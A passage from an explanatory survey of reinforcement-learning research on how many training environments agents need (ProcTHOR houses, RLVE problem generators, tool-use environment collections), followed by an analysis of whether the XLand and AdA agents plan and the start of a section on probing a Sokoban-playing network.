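If $N$ counts tasks, $N_2/N_1$ is 125 and α is about 0.05, so ten times as many tasks would reduce the shortfall by about 10%. If $N$ counts games, the ratio is 10 and α is about 0.10, so ten times as many games would reduce it by 20%. The same two scores also fit a curve that levelled off at a billion tasks, or one that is about to rise steeply. The team increased worlds and games together, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

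### Task complexity, network size and memory

The team also compared two sets of tasks that were equal in number but different in complexity. Tasks on uneven terrain, for example, are usually more complex than tasks on flat ground. The team found that low complexity can limit how much an agent gains from a larger network, perhaps because a small network already does about as well as possible on simple tasks. But the team tested each agent on tasks as complex as those it had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that training on complex tasks makes an agent more general.

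The team separately varied the size of the transformer from 6 million to 265 million weights, or from 41 million to 533 million for the whole agent. Larger networks scored higher, and the improvement was greater when agents had more trials in which to adapt. The power law above roughly fits these results if *N* is the number of weights in the transformer. But the largest transformer is only 44 times the size of the smallest, a narrow range for inferring a law, and the agents were still improving slowly when training ended. The largest network also needs the most computing at every step, so it isn't always the best choice for a given amount of computing.

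Longer memories also improved scores. The team varied the number of stored activations per layer from 100 to 700, which gives the six-layer transformer a theoretical reach of 600 to 4,200 time steps. Scores after five trials kept improving as this reach grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though five of the longest trials take only 1,500 steps. The team concludes that the transformer can use stored activations more easily than the traces they leave in later ones.

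The team changed other settings between experiments and warns against comparing scores from different experiments. These results therefore can't show whether ten times as many games would help more than a network ten times as large.

### From ten houses to ten thousand

*ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller curve of performance against the number of environments. The paper describes a generator of furnished houses for training simulated household robots. The generator draws up a floor plan from one of 16 room specifications, then adds doors, lighting and furniture from a library of 1,633 objects. The houses have one to ten rooms, and a workstation with four graphics processors generated 10,000 of them in an hour.

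Deitke and colleagues trained agents to find an object of a given kind in a house, which the agents saw through a camera. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 houses and tested them in scenes from four other sources. ArchitecTHOR contains ten houses and AI2-iTHOR contains single rooms, all designed by artists. RoboTHOR uses wall panels and floors with distinctive textures, and HM3D uses three-dimensional scans of real buildings. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent found the object.

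| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | AI2-iTHOR | HM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 28.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 20.9 | 42.0 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 17.2 | 33.1 | 53.0 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 64.9 | 9.7 |

In RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, every tenfold increase in houses raised the success rate by 11 to 13 percentage points, so going from 10 to 100 houses helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At that rate, an agent would need hundreds of millions of houses to succeed every time in RoboTHOR, and the gains would probably shrink well before then.

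The other two columns are less regular. The dip in ArchitecTHOR at 1,000 houses is small and could be noise, since the test set has only ten houses. In HM3D, agents trained on 10,000 houses did no better than those trained on 100. When Deitke and colleagues trained their main agent further on HM3D's own training scenes, its success rate rose from 9% to 53%. The agent evidently needed to learn things from the scans that it didn't learn from more generated houses, such as how scans look or how real buildings are laid out.

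Deitke and colleagues trained each agent until it succeeded in 80% of attempts in its own training houses, rather than for the same number of steps. Agents with more houses may have needed longer to reach 80%, so some of the improvement could come from the extra practice. But an agent with only ten houses probably would not have caught up by practising longer. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on 50 mazes, its score on new mazes fell as training went on.

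### Random worlds with no shared physics

A house generator gives every house the same physics, so an agent can assume that walls will block its way in the next house too. In *OmniRL*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) removed most such regularities by generating each task from a randomised table, which gives the reward and the probabilities of the possible next states for every state and action. They trained a model on hundreds of thousands of these tasks. Like AdA, it adapts to a new task without changing its weights.

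The supply of tables is practically unlimited. With 16 states, 5 actions and no randomness, a table has 80 entries, each specifying one of 16 next states. That gives 16⁸⁰, or about 10⁹⁶, possible tables before counting different rewards. Many describe the same task with the states renamed, but 16 states can be renamed in at most about 2 × 10¹³ ways, so the number of different tasks is still enormous.

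A related paper, *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, calls its generator of such tables AnyMDP and aims to minimize the tasks' built-in regularities. Training on random tables can teach an agent how to explore and how to use what it finds, but it gives the agent few facts to rely on in a new world. For example, an agent in a maze can usually assume that stepping left undoes a step to the right, while in a random table it has to try both actions. An agent trained on random tables may therefore be able to adapt to more kinds of world but need longer in each.

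*ICR-RL* (2025), which proposes a competing method, objects that OmniRL works only with discrete states and actions and depends on massive training on such tasks. Training on hundreds of thousands of tables also doesn't show how performance depends on the number of tables, which requires comparing models trained on different numbers of them.

### Language models trained on 1 to 256 problem generators

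In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison with language models. They wrote 400 environments by hand, each consisting of a question template, a program that generates problems and a program that checks answers. In one environment the model has to sort a list of numbers, in another it has to solve a Sudoku, and in another it has to find a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. Each can produce unlimited problems, so an environment here is more like a Procgen game than a Procgen level. But the model only has to reason and give a single answer, not act in a world that changes in response.

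Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and generated 50 problems from each. They built training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments from the rest, with each larger set including the smaller ones. The smallest contains only multiplication. The next adds division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 adds problems such as finding the shortest path through a network.

They trained four language models separately on each set, with otherwise identical settings. One model has 7 billion weights and had received only its initial pretraining. The other three have 1.5 billion weights each and had already received various kinds of training in reasoning. Training on more environments consistently improved all four models' results on the 50 unseen ones.

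Each update uses 128 problems, so after 400 updates a model has learned from 51,200. With one environment, all of them are multiplication problems, while with 256, each environment contributes about 200 on average. Both cases use the same number of updates, so extra training can't explain why the larger set works better. The amount of computing may still differ somewhat, because the training program generates additional problems and discards those that give the model nothing to learn from.

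This is the clearest evidence that variety helps language models, but some of the test environments are similar to the training ones. In one held-out environment, the model must find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The training set of 256 environments includes at least five other spanning-tree problems, but the set of 16 includes none. Another held-out environment is a number puzzle called CountdownClose, and the larger set includes a related puzzle, CountdownEqual. Part of the improvement from 16 to 256 environments may therefore come from training on problems similar to the test problems.

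The experiment also tried only one set of environments at each small size. A model trained only on shortest paths might do better or worse on the test than one trained only on multiplication. Training several models on different single environments would show how much the choice matters.

### Keeping 256 environments at the right difficulty

The number of environments also affects how difficult the problems become. Each of Zeng and colleagues' environments has numbered difficulty levels, and training starts at level 0. Once the model has made at least 128 attempts at the highest available level, the program makes the next level available if at least 90% of them were correct. Otherwise it resets the count and keeps the same range. Problems come from at most the four highest available levels. A model that trains on one environment therefore has many more chances to reach high levels than one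 that divides its time among 256.

The difficulty of the problems matters because of how the models learn. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. When answers are simply right or wrong and the model is right with probability *p*, the chance of this is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}.$$

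This is about 0.00003 at *p* = 0.5, so almost every problem is useful, but it rises to 0.85 at *p* = 0.99, where most problems are wasted. Rutherford and colleagues' learnability score is highest at intermediate success rates for a similar reason.

Zeng and colleagues compared their adaptive difficulty levels with fixed ranges by training the larger model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. A sorting problem has about 3 numbers at level 0, about 20 at level 20 and more than 40,000 at level 100. With only levels 0 and 1, the model eventually mastered every problem and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, it kept learning slowly, but most problems were too hard to be useful. Adaptive levels kept more problems useful than any of the fixed ranges.

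The researchers then tested the effect of difficulty with the number of environments fixed at 256. After 400 updates with adaptive levels, the highest available level ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. They also trained the same four models on a fixed range of levels, from 0 to 20. These models did worse on the unseen environments than the models trained with adaptive levels. A large number of environments therefore helps less if many of their problems are too easy or too hard for the model.

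In their largest run, Zeng and colleagues trained one of the small models on all 400 environments. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points after about 1,100 hours of training on an advanced graphics processor. The skills evidently transferred beyond the puzzles. Continuing the model's earlier training on about 136,000 problems took 3,600 hours and added only 0.49 points. But the model had already stopped improving on those problems, so the comparison shows that new material helped but doesn't establish that having 400 environments mattered.

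### Agents that use tools

Other researchers generate environments in which a language model has to act over many steps, usually by calling software tools. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large collection. A language-model agent gathers data for a type of task, such as planning a trip, and stores it in a database. The agent writes tools for searching the database, then a task, a solution and a program that checks answers. The agent then makes the task harder step by step, adding tools when needed. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks.

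To test whether training on these environments generalizes, DeepSeek trained an early version of the model on them alone. It improved substantially on three tests whose environments and tools weren't in its training. Another version, trained only on search and programming, didn't improve on them. This suggests that the kind of environment matters. DeepSeek didn't vary the number of environments, so the model might have done just as well with 200 as with 1,827.

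*Agent-World* (2026) varies the number of training environments from none to 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978. The average score in four areas of tool use rose from 18.4% without these environments to 38.5% with all of them. The largest improvements came between 10 and 500 environments, with slower gains after that. *Agent-World* interprets this as the early environments supplying important missing skills and the later ones adding finer detail. It doesn't report matched amounts of training for these scores, so longer training may explain part of the rise. The starting score of 18.4% is also a poor baseline for measuring the effect of variety, because going from no environments to ten also adds training.

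*EnvFactory* (2026) compares a much narrower range, training three sizes of the Qwen3 language model on 50, 75 and 85 environments. All three improve with each increase on a test of calling software functions over several turns. The gain from 75 to 85 is smaller than the gain from 50 to 75, which *EnvFactory* describes as diminishing returns. But the first increase adds 25 environments and the second adds only 10, so the second gain would be 40% of the first even if every environment helped equally. The full set has 2,575 tasks, about 30 per environment, so the smaller sets probably had fewer tasks as well as less variety.

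*EnvHarness* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and uses a separate procedure to turn experience from each batch of 50 environments into two or three written "skills", which the model can look up when it faces a new task. After 300 environments, there are 15 skills. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the model scored 52.13 with skills from ordinary benchmark environments, 50.37 with skills from automatically generated ones, and higher than either with skills from environments adapted to its current weaknesses. All three sources provided the same number of environments, so the differences must come from something else.

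### Comparing the curves

The table includes Procgen because it has the best-controlled curves for game-playing agents. The scores come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Source | What it counts | Range | Training budget | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | Levels of one game | 100 to 100,000 | 200 million steps each | New levels of the same game | Up to 10,000 levels needed to close the gap |
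| Deitke and colleagues | Houses | 10 to 10,000 | Until 80% success in training | Scenes from four other sources | Steady gains in two, uneven in two |
| *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* | Combinations of worlds and games | 200 million and 25 billion | Same settings for both pools | New tasks from the same generator | Larger pool better, especially for the larger network |
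| Zeng and colleagues | Problem generators | 1 to 256 | Same settings for all sets | 50 unseen generators | Consistent gains in four models |
| *Agent-World* | Tool-use environments | 0 to 1,978 | No matched total given | Four areas of tool use | 18.4% to 38.5%, slower after 500 |
| *EnvFactory* | Tool-use environments | 50 to 85 | Same procedure, total may differ | Calling functions over several turns | Gains in three sizes of model |
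| *EnvHarness* | Environments used to write skills | Up to 300 | Equal numbers from each source, weights fixed | Repairing software | Result depends on the source |

More environments generally help, but studies differ so much in what they count as one environment that no number in the table is a target for other generators. Ten thousand houses generated from 16 room specifications might contain less variety than 256 kinds of reasoning problem. Even within one generator, a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more variety. If Zeng and colleagues copied all 256 of their training environments and changed only the wording of the questions, they would have 512 environments, but an agent would learn hardly any new reasoning from the copies.

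*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares a language model trained on 25,000 real programming contest problems with one trained on 20,000 generated problems of four kinds, such as working out a program's output or its input. The second model, trained on fewer problems but more kinds, did better on mathematics tests outside its training and was more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts. The greater variety may explain this, but the generated problems could also have suited the model better for other reasons.

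How generated tasks are filtered also affects their difficulty. *Endless Terminals* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, discards those that OpenAI's o3 model fails in all 16 attempts. This removes about half of the candidates, including invalid tasks and probably some that are merely hard. A task that o3 solves 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being discarded. With DeepSeek's 100 attempts, the chance at the same success rate would be less than 1%. Two equally large collections of environments from the same generator could therefore differ considerably in difficulty.

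Larger networks seem to gain more from additional environments. This was true of AdA and in CoinRun, where the deeper network gained more from extra levels than the small one. *EnvFactory* found gains in all three sizes of its model, but its range of environments is too narrow to show much about how the gains depend on size. Zeng and colleagues' four models differ in their earlier training as well as in size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

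The best number of environments also depends on how long training lasts. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trains a language model that can interpret images, and keeps 30 of its 200 environments for testing. Every run has a fixed total of 7,680 training samples, which allows 768 samples from each of 10 environments or 48 from each of 160. If 48 samples are too few to learn a skill, the larger set may give worse results than the smaller one, even though it would do better in a longer run.

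## Whether XLand and AdA agents plan: behaviour and internal representations

Training on more environments can raise an agent's score whether the agent plans or just acquires more heuristics. Researchers have studied how the XLand agent and AdA solve their tasks mostly by watching them in unusual situations. In XLand, Stooke and colleagues also recorded the agent's value estimates, its running predictions of future reward, and looked for patterns in its network's activity. Either planning or heuristics could explain nearly all of these observations, but in most cases a further experiment could help tell which.

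### Changing goals

In one test task, the XLand agent could earn reward in any of three ways. One was to put a black pyramid on an orange floor, and another was to put the pyramid near a yellow sphere. At the start the agent could see the pyramid and the floor but not the sphere, which was behind the agent. Its value estimate for the whole goal was close to its estimate for the floor option. After about 2.5 seconds it saw the sphere. The estimate for the sphere option rose sharply, the estimate for the whole goal followed, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

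Stooke and colleagues think this hints at "intentional decisions about which options to satisfy". *Building agents that know how to experiment*, a 2021 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, credits the agent with a "robust option evaluation capability". But the designers built this comparison into the network. They also trained the estimate for the whole goal to be at least as high as the estimate for each option, and this holds about 90% of the time when a goal has several options. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explanatory essay from the same year, finds the switch "much, much less impressive" because the network was designed for such goals.

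The jump in the estimate doesn't require planning either. An object in view is usually easier to reach than one the agent has yet to find, so the network can learn to expect more reward when a useful object appears, without working out how to get there. An experimenter could test this by putting the sphere in plain sight but reachable only by a long detour, with the orange floor close by. An agent that worked out the route would stick with the floor, while one that reacted to the sight of the sphere would switch. The detour would have to be of a kind the agent had never met, because otherwise the agent could have learned to recognise slow routes by sight.

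Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an episode, which could have given stronger evidence of planning. If the agent had built a map while pursuing the first goal and used it to plan, it should have reached the second goal sooner than an agent whose memory had just been wiped, but the two scored almost the same.

The simplest explanation is that the agent reacts only to its current goal. But a map may save little time when each goal is a single condition, and an average over 500 tasks could hide a benefit in a few of them. A better test would use only tasks in which the agent had passed the second goal's object earlier and could no longer see it. Returning by a shortcut it had never taken would suggest planning, whereas retracing its steps would require only memory.

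### The improvised ramp

In another task, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation the world generator never produces in training. The agent moved around the block below the pyramid and threw objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent held the slab in place with its freeze gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

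Stooke and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the agent's throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden underneath the objects, or it may have had a habit of stirring things up when it didn't know what to do, which they call "simply an emergent heuristic behaviour". Neither explanation implies that the agent built a ramp on purpose, although it looks as if it did.

The agent's value estimate is also evidence against foresight. It rose rapidly once the slab was in place and the agent could see the pyramid beyond it. If the agent had picked up the slab to build a ramp, we would expect the estimate to rise somewhat before the throw. This evidence is weak, because a network could form a plan that its value estimate doesn't reflect. Freezing the slab is harder to explain as an accident. The agent may have foreseen that the slab would slip, or it may have learned in training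 that freezing a moving object often leads to reward.

The case study describes a single episode. Repeating it with several kinds of object would better show whether the agent was building a ramp. If it was, it would choose slabs over spheres and throw them towards the ledge, and it would do so less often if the pyramid were on the ground. If it was only moving objects around, it would throw whatever was nearest in any direction.

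Stooke and colleagues also gave the agent tasks that required several ramps to climb several floors, and it never earned any reward. Lucky throws would roughly explain this result. If an agent gets a usable ramp in 30% of episodes (an invented figure), it would get two in a row in about 9% and three in about 3%, and fewer still if it ran out of time. An agent that understood what the first slab had done should find the second ramp easier. But building several ramps is also physically harder, so an agent that plans but has poor control could fail too.

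DeepMind wrote in its announcement that it is difficult to pinpoint whether any such behaviour is intentional, because the behaviours often appear accidental but occur consistently.

### Rearranging three cubes

In the third case study, a small logic puzzle, the agent is in an open room with a black, a purple and a yellow cube. The black and yellow cubes must each be near the purple one but not near each other. The solution is to put the cubes in a line with the purple one in the middle. Only one of the eight combinations of true and false conditions earns reward, and far fewer than one in eight physical arrangements satisfy it.

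The agent began by bringing the cubes together. At about 10 seconds it looked at the result, in which the yellow and black cubes were too close, and moved the cubes again. It kept looking and rearranging until, at around 50 seconds, it happened on an arrangement that worked. It looked the cubes over and then left them alone, so it had recognised the solution by sight.

Stooke and colleagues suggest that experimenting like this could be a general "heuristic *fallback* behaviour" for when the agent can't solve a task through understanding. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made the same point more critically in 2021, writing that the agent can tell when it has reached its goal but is less able to plan an efficient way to reach it. Another commenter thought the behaviour was more impressive than it sounds, since the agent has to pick relevant objects, experiment only when it has no better idea,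 and stop as soon as something works.

Counting the agent's attempts over many episodes would show how much it works out in advance. Suppose it always spaces the cubes correctly and only has to choose which one goes in the middle. An agent that reasons from the goal would need one attempt. An agent that chooses at random would need two on average if it never repeats a failure, and three if it forgets its failures. An average near two would therefore be evidence of memory but not of planning. An agent could also solve the puzzle at the first attempt by following a rule such as "the cube that two conditions mention goes in the middle", so the test would need to include larger puzzles in which this rule fails.

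The repeated reshuffling in this episode fits trial and error much better than a plan made in advance. An agent might still plan each short movement, such as how to carry a cube around another one, while choosing the arrangement by trial and error.

### Anticipating other players

The agent's play against others improved between the fourth and fifth generations in ways that can look like foresight. In hide and seek, the fourth-generation seeker stood still once it could see its opponent and didn't react until the opponent moved out of view. The fifth-generation seeker followed its opponent closely and rarely lost sight of it. The fifth-generation hider often ran up a ramp to the far side of a platform, which forced the seeker to go around.

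A policy can behave like this without predicting anything. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* compares the XLand agent to OpenAI Five, an earlier system for the video game Dota 2, which seemed to anticipate its opponents because it had met many similar situations and learned which actions worked in them. An experimenter could test between the two explanations with an opponent that has an odd habit, such as always doubling back after it goes behind a wall. A planner that had noticed the habit could wait at the end of the wall where the opponent went in.

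In a game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, the agent earned reward for holding a sphere as long as its opponent wasn't holding the colour that beats it. The opponent always tried to get the yellow sphere, which beats black. The fifth-generation agent stole the yellow sphere and kept it from the opponent. It didn't seek out the purple sphere, which beats yellow and which the opponent wasn't trying to get. This works, but an agent that compared its options by their consequences should have found the easier one.

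Stooke and colleagues also had 13 versions of the final-generation agent, saved at different points in training, play each other in 1,000 worlds per pairing. Each agent could choose between two equally distant spheres, one of which let it avoid conflict with the other player. Later versions avoided conflict more often, even though this didn't on average raise their return. They could have learned to do this in other tasks, where it did raise their return. A planner might also avoid conflict to protect its return, since early versions, which didn't avoid conflict, did worse against more highly trained opponents.

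The agent failed completely at leading another player to a particular floor, even when that player always followed it. Stooke and colleagues say that it lacked "the theory-of-mind to manipulate the co-player's movements". It couldn't see the other player's goal, so it would have had to move around and watch how the other player responded. The agent that spent most of a minute rearranging cubes didn't try this. Its experimentation seems tied to objects, although a planner that had never met a follower might not think to try this either. The agent can handle a new goal partway through an episode, so an experimenter could give it an unrelated goal while the other player follows it, then ask it to lead. Success on the first attempt would suggest that it had learned how the other player behaves and could use this to predict the effect of its own movements.

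### Falling into gaps

In another group of hand-made tasks, a chasm separates the agent from an object, and anything that falls in can't get out. The agent should build a ramp across, but it walks into the chasm instead. Agents can get out of every region in the training worlds, and Stooke and colleagues conclude that agents "assume that they cannot get trapped".

This failure is weaker evidence against planning than it seems. An agent that always walks towards its target will fall in, but so will a planner that wrongly expects a way back up because there always was one in training. The failure therefore shows that the agent's knowledge of its world is incomplete, whether or not it plans.

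An experimenter could help separate the two by training the agent further in worlds with inescapable pits until it learned to avoid them, then testing it with another kind of trap, such as a ledge it can drop down to but not leave. An agent that had learned to stay away from the edges of pits would have no reason to avoid the ledge, whereas one that predicted where it could still go after each move would avoid both.

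### What the XLand agent's network represents

To study the agent's internal representations, Stooke and colleagues recorded the outputs of three parts of its network over 30,000 episodes on test tasks. These were the memory, the part that encodes the goal, and the goal-attention module, which combines the two. They summarised each part's outputs with a Kohonen network, a method for mapping high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

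The map is a disc of points, each representing one pattern of activity. During fitting, the method takes a recorded pattern, finds the point that matches it best, and shifts the patterns represented by that point and its neighbours slightly towards the recorded one. After many repetitions, neighbouring points represent similar patterns. The researchers then chose a property, such as "the agent is holding an object", and calculated how often it was true among the recorded moments assigned to each point. If it was true at some points and false at others, the position on the map showed whether the agent was holding an object.

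They measured this with balanced accuracy. A simple classifier answers "true" for every point where the property holds more often than some threshold, and its balanced accuracy is

$$\mathrm{BAC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

Here *TP* and *FN* count the true cases that the classifier gets right and wrong, and *TN* and *FP* count the false cases it gets right and wrong. The researchers used the threshold that gave the best result, and considered a property represented if the balanced accuracy reached 0.8.

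If the agent is holding an object in 100 of 1,000 moments, a classifier that always answers "false" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5. A classifier that correctly labels 85 of the 100 true cases and 720 of the 900 false ones scores about 0.83 and passes, even though 180 of its 265 "true" answers are wrong. A property can therefore pass the test when the map gives only a rough indication of it.

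The memory and the goal-attention module both represented whether the episode had just begun and whether the agent was holding an object. The goal encoder represented the number of options, but the goal-attention module did not. The network also represented whether the agent was in a rewarding state. This last result is largely due to the network's design, because part of the network was trained to predict which of the goal's conditions hold, and working out from those whether the goal is satisfied takes only a little logic.

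None of the three parts represented the conditions of every option in the goal, including those the agent wasn't pursuing. Stooke and colleagues infer that the agent attends mainly to what matters for its current option. That would be surprising if the agent continually compared its options in detail, but a planner that had settled on one could reasonably ignore the others. The result also depends on the method, because a two-dimensional map keeps only the largest differences between patterns. A classifier trained directly on the network's activity might still find information that this test missed.

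Everything in this analysis except the value estimates concerns the present, and a system can track the present without considering possible futures, as a thermostat does. An agent whose internal state represents that it is holding a cube may be about to compare places to put it, or it may have a learned response to holding cubes. The value estimate concerns the future, but it is a single number. A network can learn that certain scenes usually lead to reward without representing any sequence of actions.

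To show that the agent plans, a researcher would have to find the planned actions in its network before the agent carries them out, for example by predicting from the network's activity which object the agent will pick up ten seconds later. Accurate predictions wouldn't be enough, because an agent that follows heuristics is often predictable too. If it always goes to the nearest sphere, a classifier that detects the nearest sphere will predict its next move. The researcher would also have to change the suspected plan inside the network and check that the agent's behaviour changes, as Bush and colleagues did with a much smaller agent that plays Sokoban.

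### AdA's experiments and the Spacer Tool task

The evidence for planning in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* comes from AdA's behaviour, mainly how it tries combinations of objects and uses the results many trials later. But an agent with a long memory that tried new pairs, avoided pairs that failed and repeated pairs that worked would look the same to an observer, even if it didn't plan its experiments.

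An agent that plans should be able to combine facts it has learned separately. Suppose AdA finds in one trial that a sphere and a cube make a pyramid. In the next trial, the experimenter supplies a pyramid, and AdA finds that a pyramid and a slab make the goal object. The third trial has no pyramid. An agent that only repeats what worked would look for one and then go back to experimenting. A planner would instead make a pyramid from the sphere and the cube and combine it with the slab, even though it had never done both steps in the same trial.

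Showing AdA the rules in advance would be another way to test whether it plans. Several of the team's probe tasks come in two versions, with the rules hidden or visible. In Irreversible Production, some rules lead to dead ends. When the rules are visible, a planner could avoid every dead end in its first trial, but an agent that learns only by trying would still run into some.

AdA's responses to demonstrations suggest that it mostly repeats what it has seen. In Small Workstation, the player has to combine eight objects on a high plateau. A clean demonstration didn't improve AdA's results, because AdA knocked other objects out of place and ended up in situations that the demonstration hadn't covered. A planner that had learned the rules could have worked out how to continue. But AdA also tends to forget some of the rules when a solution needs three or more, so it may struggle to remember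 the rules rather than to use them.

AdA fails at Spacer Tool, the task of pushing two untouchable objects together with a third, even after watching a person do it. It also fails at Transform to Transport, which has the same restriction but is solved by turning one of the objects into something safe to carry, moving it, and turning it back. The copy of AdA that the team fine-tuned on the probe tasks couldn't solve either task.

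Both solutions require an indirect step that brings no reward by itself, and planning helps find such steps. People solved Spacer Tool within a few trials, but they already knew that one object can push another. AdA may never have learned this, and a planner can't use an effect it doesn't know about. The fine-tuned copy's failure also shows that 100 billion steps of training, followed by practice on these tasks, were not enough for it to discover the solution by chance.

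A fairer test would teach AdA the missing fact separately. Its training could include many tasks in which one object pushes another and touching either is harmless, along with tasks in which touching an object destroys it, but none that combine the two. If AdA then solved Spacer Tool in its first few trials, it would probably be combining what it knew about pushing and about touching. If it needed practice with the combination, that would suggest it relies on a stock of learned responses.

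AdA's first-trial scores hardly depend on how many trials it has, so they are not evidence that it plans across trials. Even careful experimentation could come from training alone. The networks that Mikulik and colleagues studied experimented almost ideally in small problems, and they could have done so without searching while they acted.

### How researchers interpreted the XLand agent

The XLand paper's abstract lists the behaviours that look most like planning, which are trial-and-error experimentation, simple tool use, option switching and cooperation, as "emergent heuristic behaviours". Elsewhere in the paper, Stooke and colleagues use stronger language. They write that a jump in the value estimate suggests the agent "understands that it has found a solution", and they call a pattern of activity that appears after success a "content" state. Both phrases describe recognising success,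 which an agent can do without having planned it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, shared DeepMind's announcement on LessWrong in July 2021. He called the agent "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI", after the first and smallest of OpenAI's GPT language models. He expected that two more papers and a few orders of magnitude more computing would produce the equivalent of GPT-3. When a commenter objected that the agent seemed to try things at random, he replied that such agents "don't seem smart exactly" and appear to follow "pretty simple general strategies". His forecast depends on these strategies continuing to improve with larger networks and more varied training. He also counts a system as an agent if it behaves in a goal-directed way, so the forecast could come true without any internal search.

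Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving his personal views, argued in *Building agents that know how to experiment* that readers would make too much of the result. He thought the agents had learned general strategies for a specific class of games in XLand, not "general planning" or general strategies for solving problems. He predicted that they would fail in any environment that didn't closely resemble XLand, and at goals they had no way to represent, such as moving all the pyramids near each other.

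Shah starts from a rule of thumb he calls "Diversity is all you need". Under this rule, an agent should cope with a change in some feature, such as the colour of a pyramid, if training varied that feature, and generally fail if it didn't. He presents the rule as a first approximation, and it fits the CoinRun agents that ignored a moved coin.

The rule also explains most of the failures of the XLand agent and AdA. Training never included an inescapable pit or a player that the agent could lead, and it rarely if ever required AdA to push one object with another. The XLand agent does cope when its goal changes partway through an episode, which never happened in training, but the network's design helps because the memory never receives the goal. The improvised ramp may be another exception. If the agent built it on purpose, it went beyond anything its training had required, but if it only threw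 objects until one landed well, it was using a habit that training could easily have taught it.

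## Inside smaller agents: a Sokoban planner and a maze solver

Researchers have found planned moves inside small networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and have changed those plans to see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. Another group found where a Procgen maze network represents the position of its goal, but not how it works out a route there.

### Why Sokoban rewards looking ahead

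In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner stays there for good. Other mistakes are harder to spot. If one target lies in the only corridor leading to the other three, filling it first makes the level impossible. That push looks like progress, and the problem may only become apparent dozens of moves later.

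In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues generated about a million Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on a 10×10 grid whose outer squares are walls. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for each step. They also collected medium levels, which one trained agent had failed in ten attempts, and hard levels, which a stronger agent had failed in ten attempts.

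### A network without a built-in planner

Their network, called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory laid out like the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them using the current image and the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. The memory carries over to the next move, so a computation can continue while the agent is walking. The designers did not include a model of the game or a procedure for comparing sequences of moves.

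After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the standard set. A network without memory solved 96%, although it had about 25 times as many weights. An agent that learned an explicit model of the game and used it to simulate future moves solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues also trained agents on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels. After training on 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, the gap was 33.5 points. DRC(3,3) has about 17% more weights but does about three times as much computation, so the extra computation may matter more than the extra weights. Agents trained on 1,000 levels did worse even on their training levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that larger sets provide a natural curriculum, as Cobbe and colleagues suggested for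 Procgen.

The agents also had to solve levels with seven boxes after training only on levels with four. The success rate fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1).

A large stock of heuristics could also generalise to new levels, so Guez and colleagues tested whether the agent benefits from extra computation before it moves. They made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, during which its network kept computing but received no new information. DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while a network whose memory wasn't laid out as a grid didn't improve. We would expect this if the agent plans, but the test doesn't show what the network computes during the extra steps.

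### Reading plans from the network's memory

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps and looked for two kinds of information about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. In both cases the answer is up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode ended.

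They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict these answers from the network's memory. The smallest probe takes as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. It has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five answers, so it can do little route planning by itself.

Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of a probe's "up" answers that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of true "up" squares that it finds:

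$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a probe labels ten squares "up", eight of those labels are correct, and there are twelve true "up" squares, then *P* is 0.8, *R* is 0.67 and the score is about 0.73. Averaging the scores for all five answers gives each rare direction as much weight as "never".

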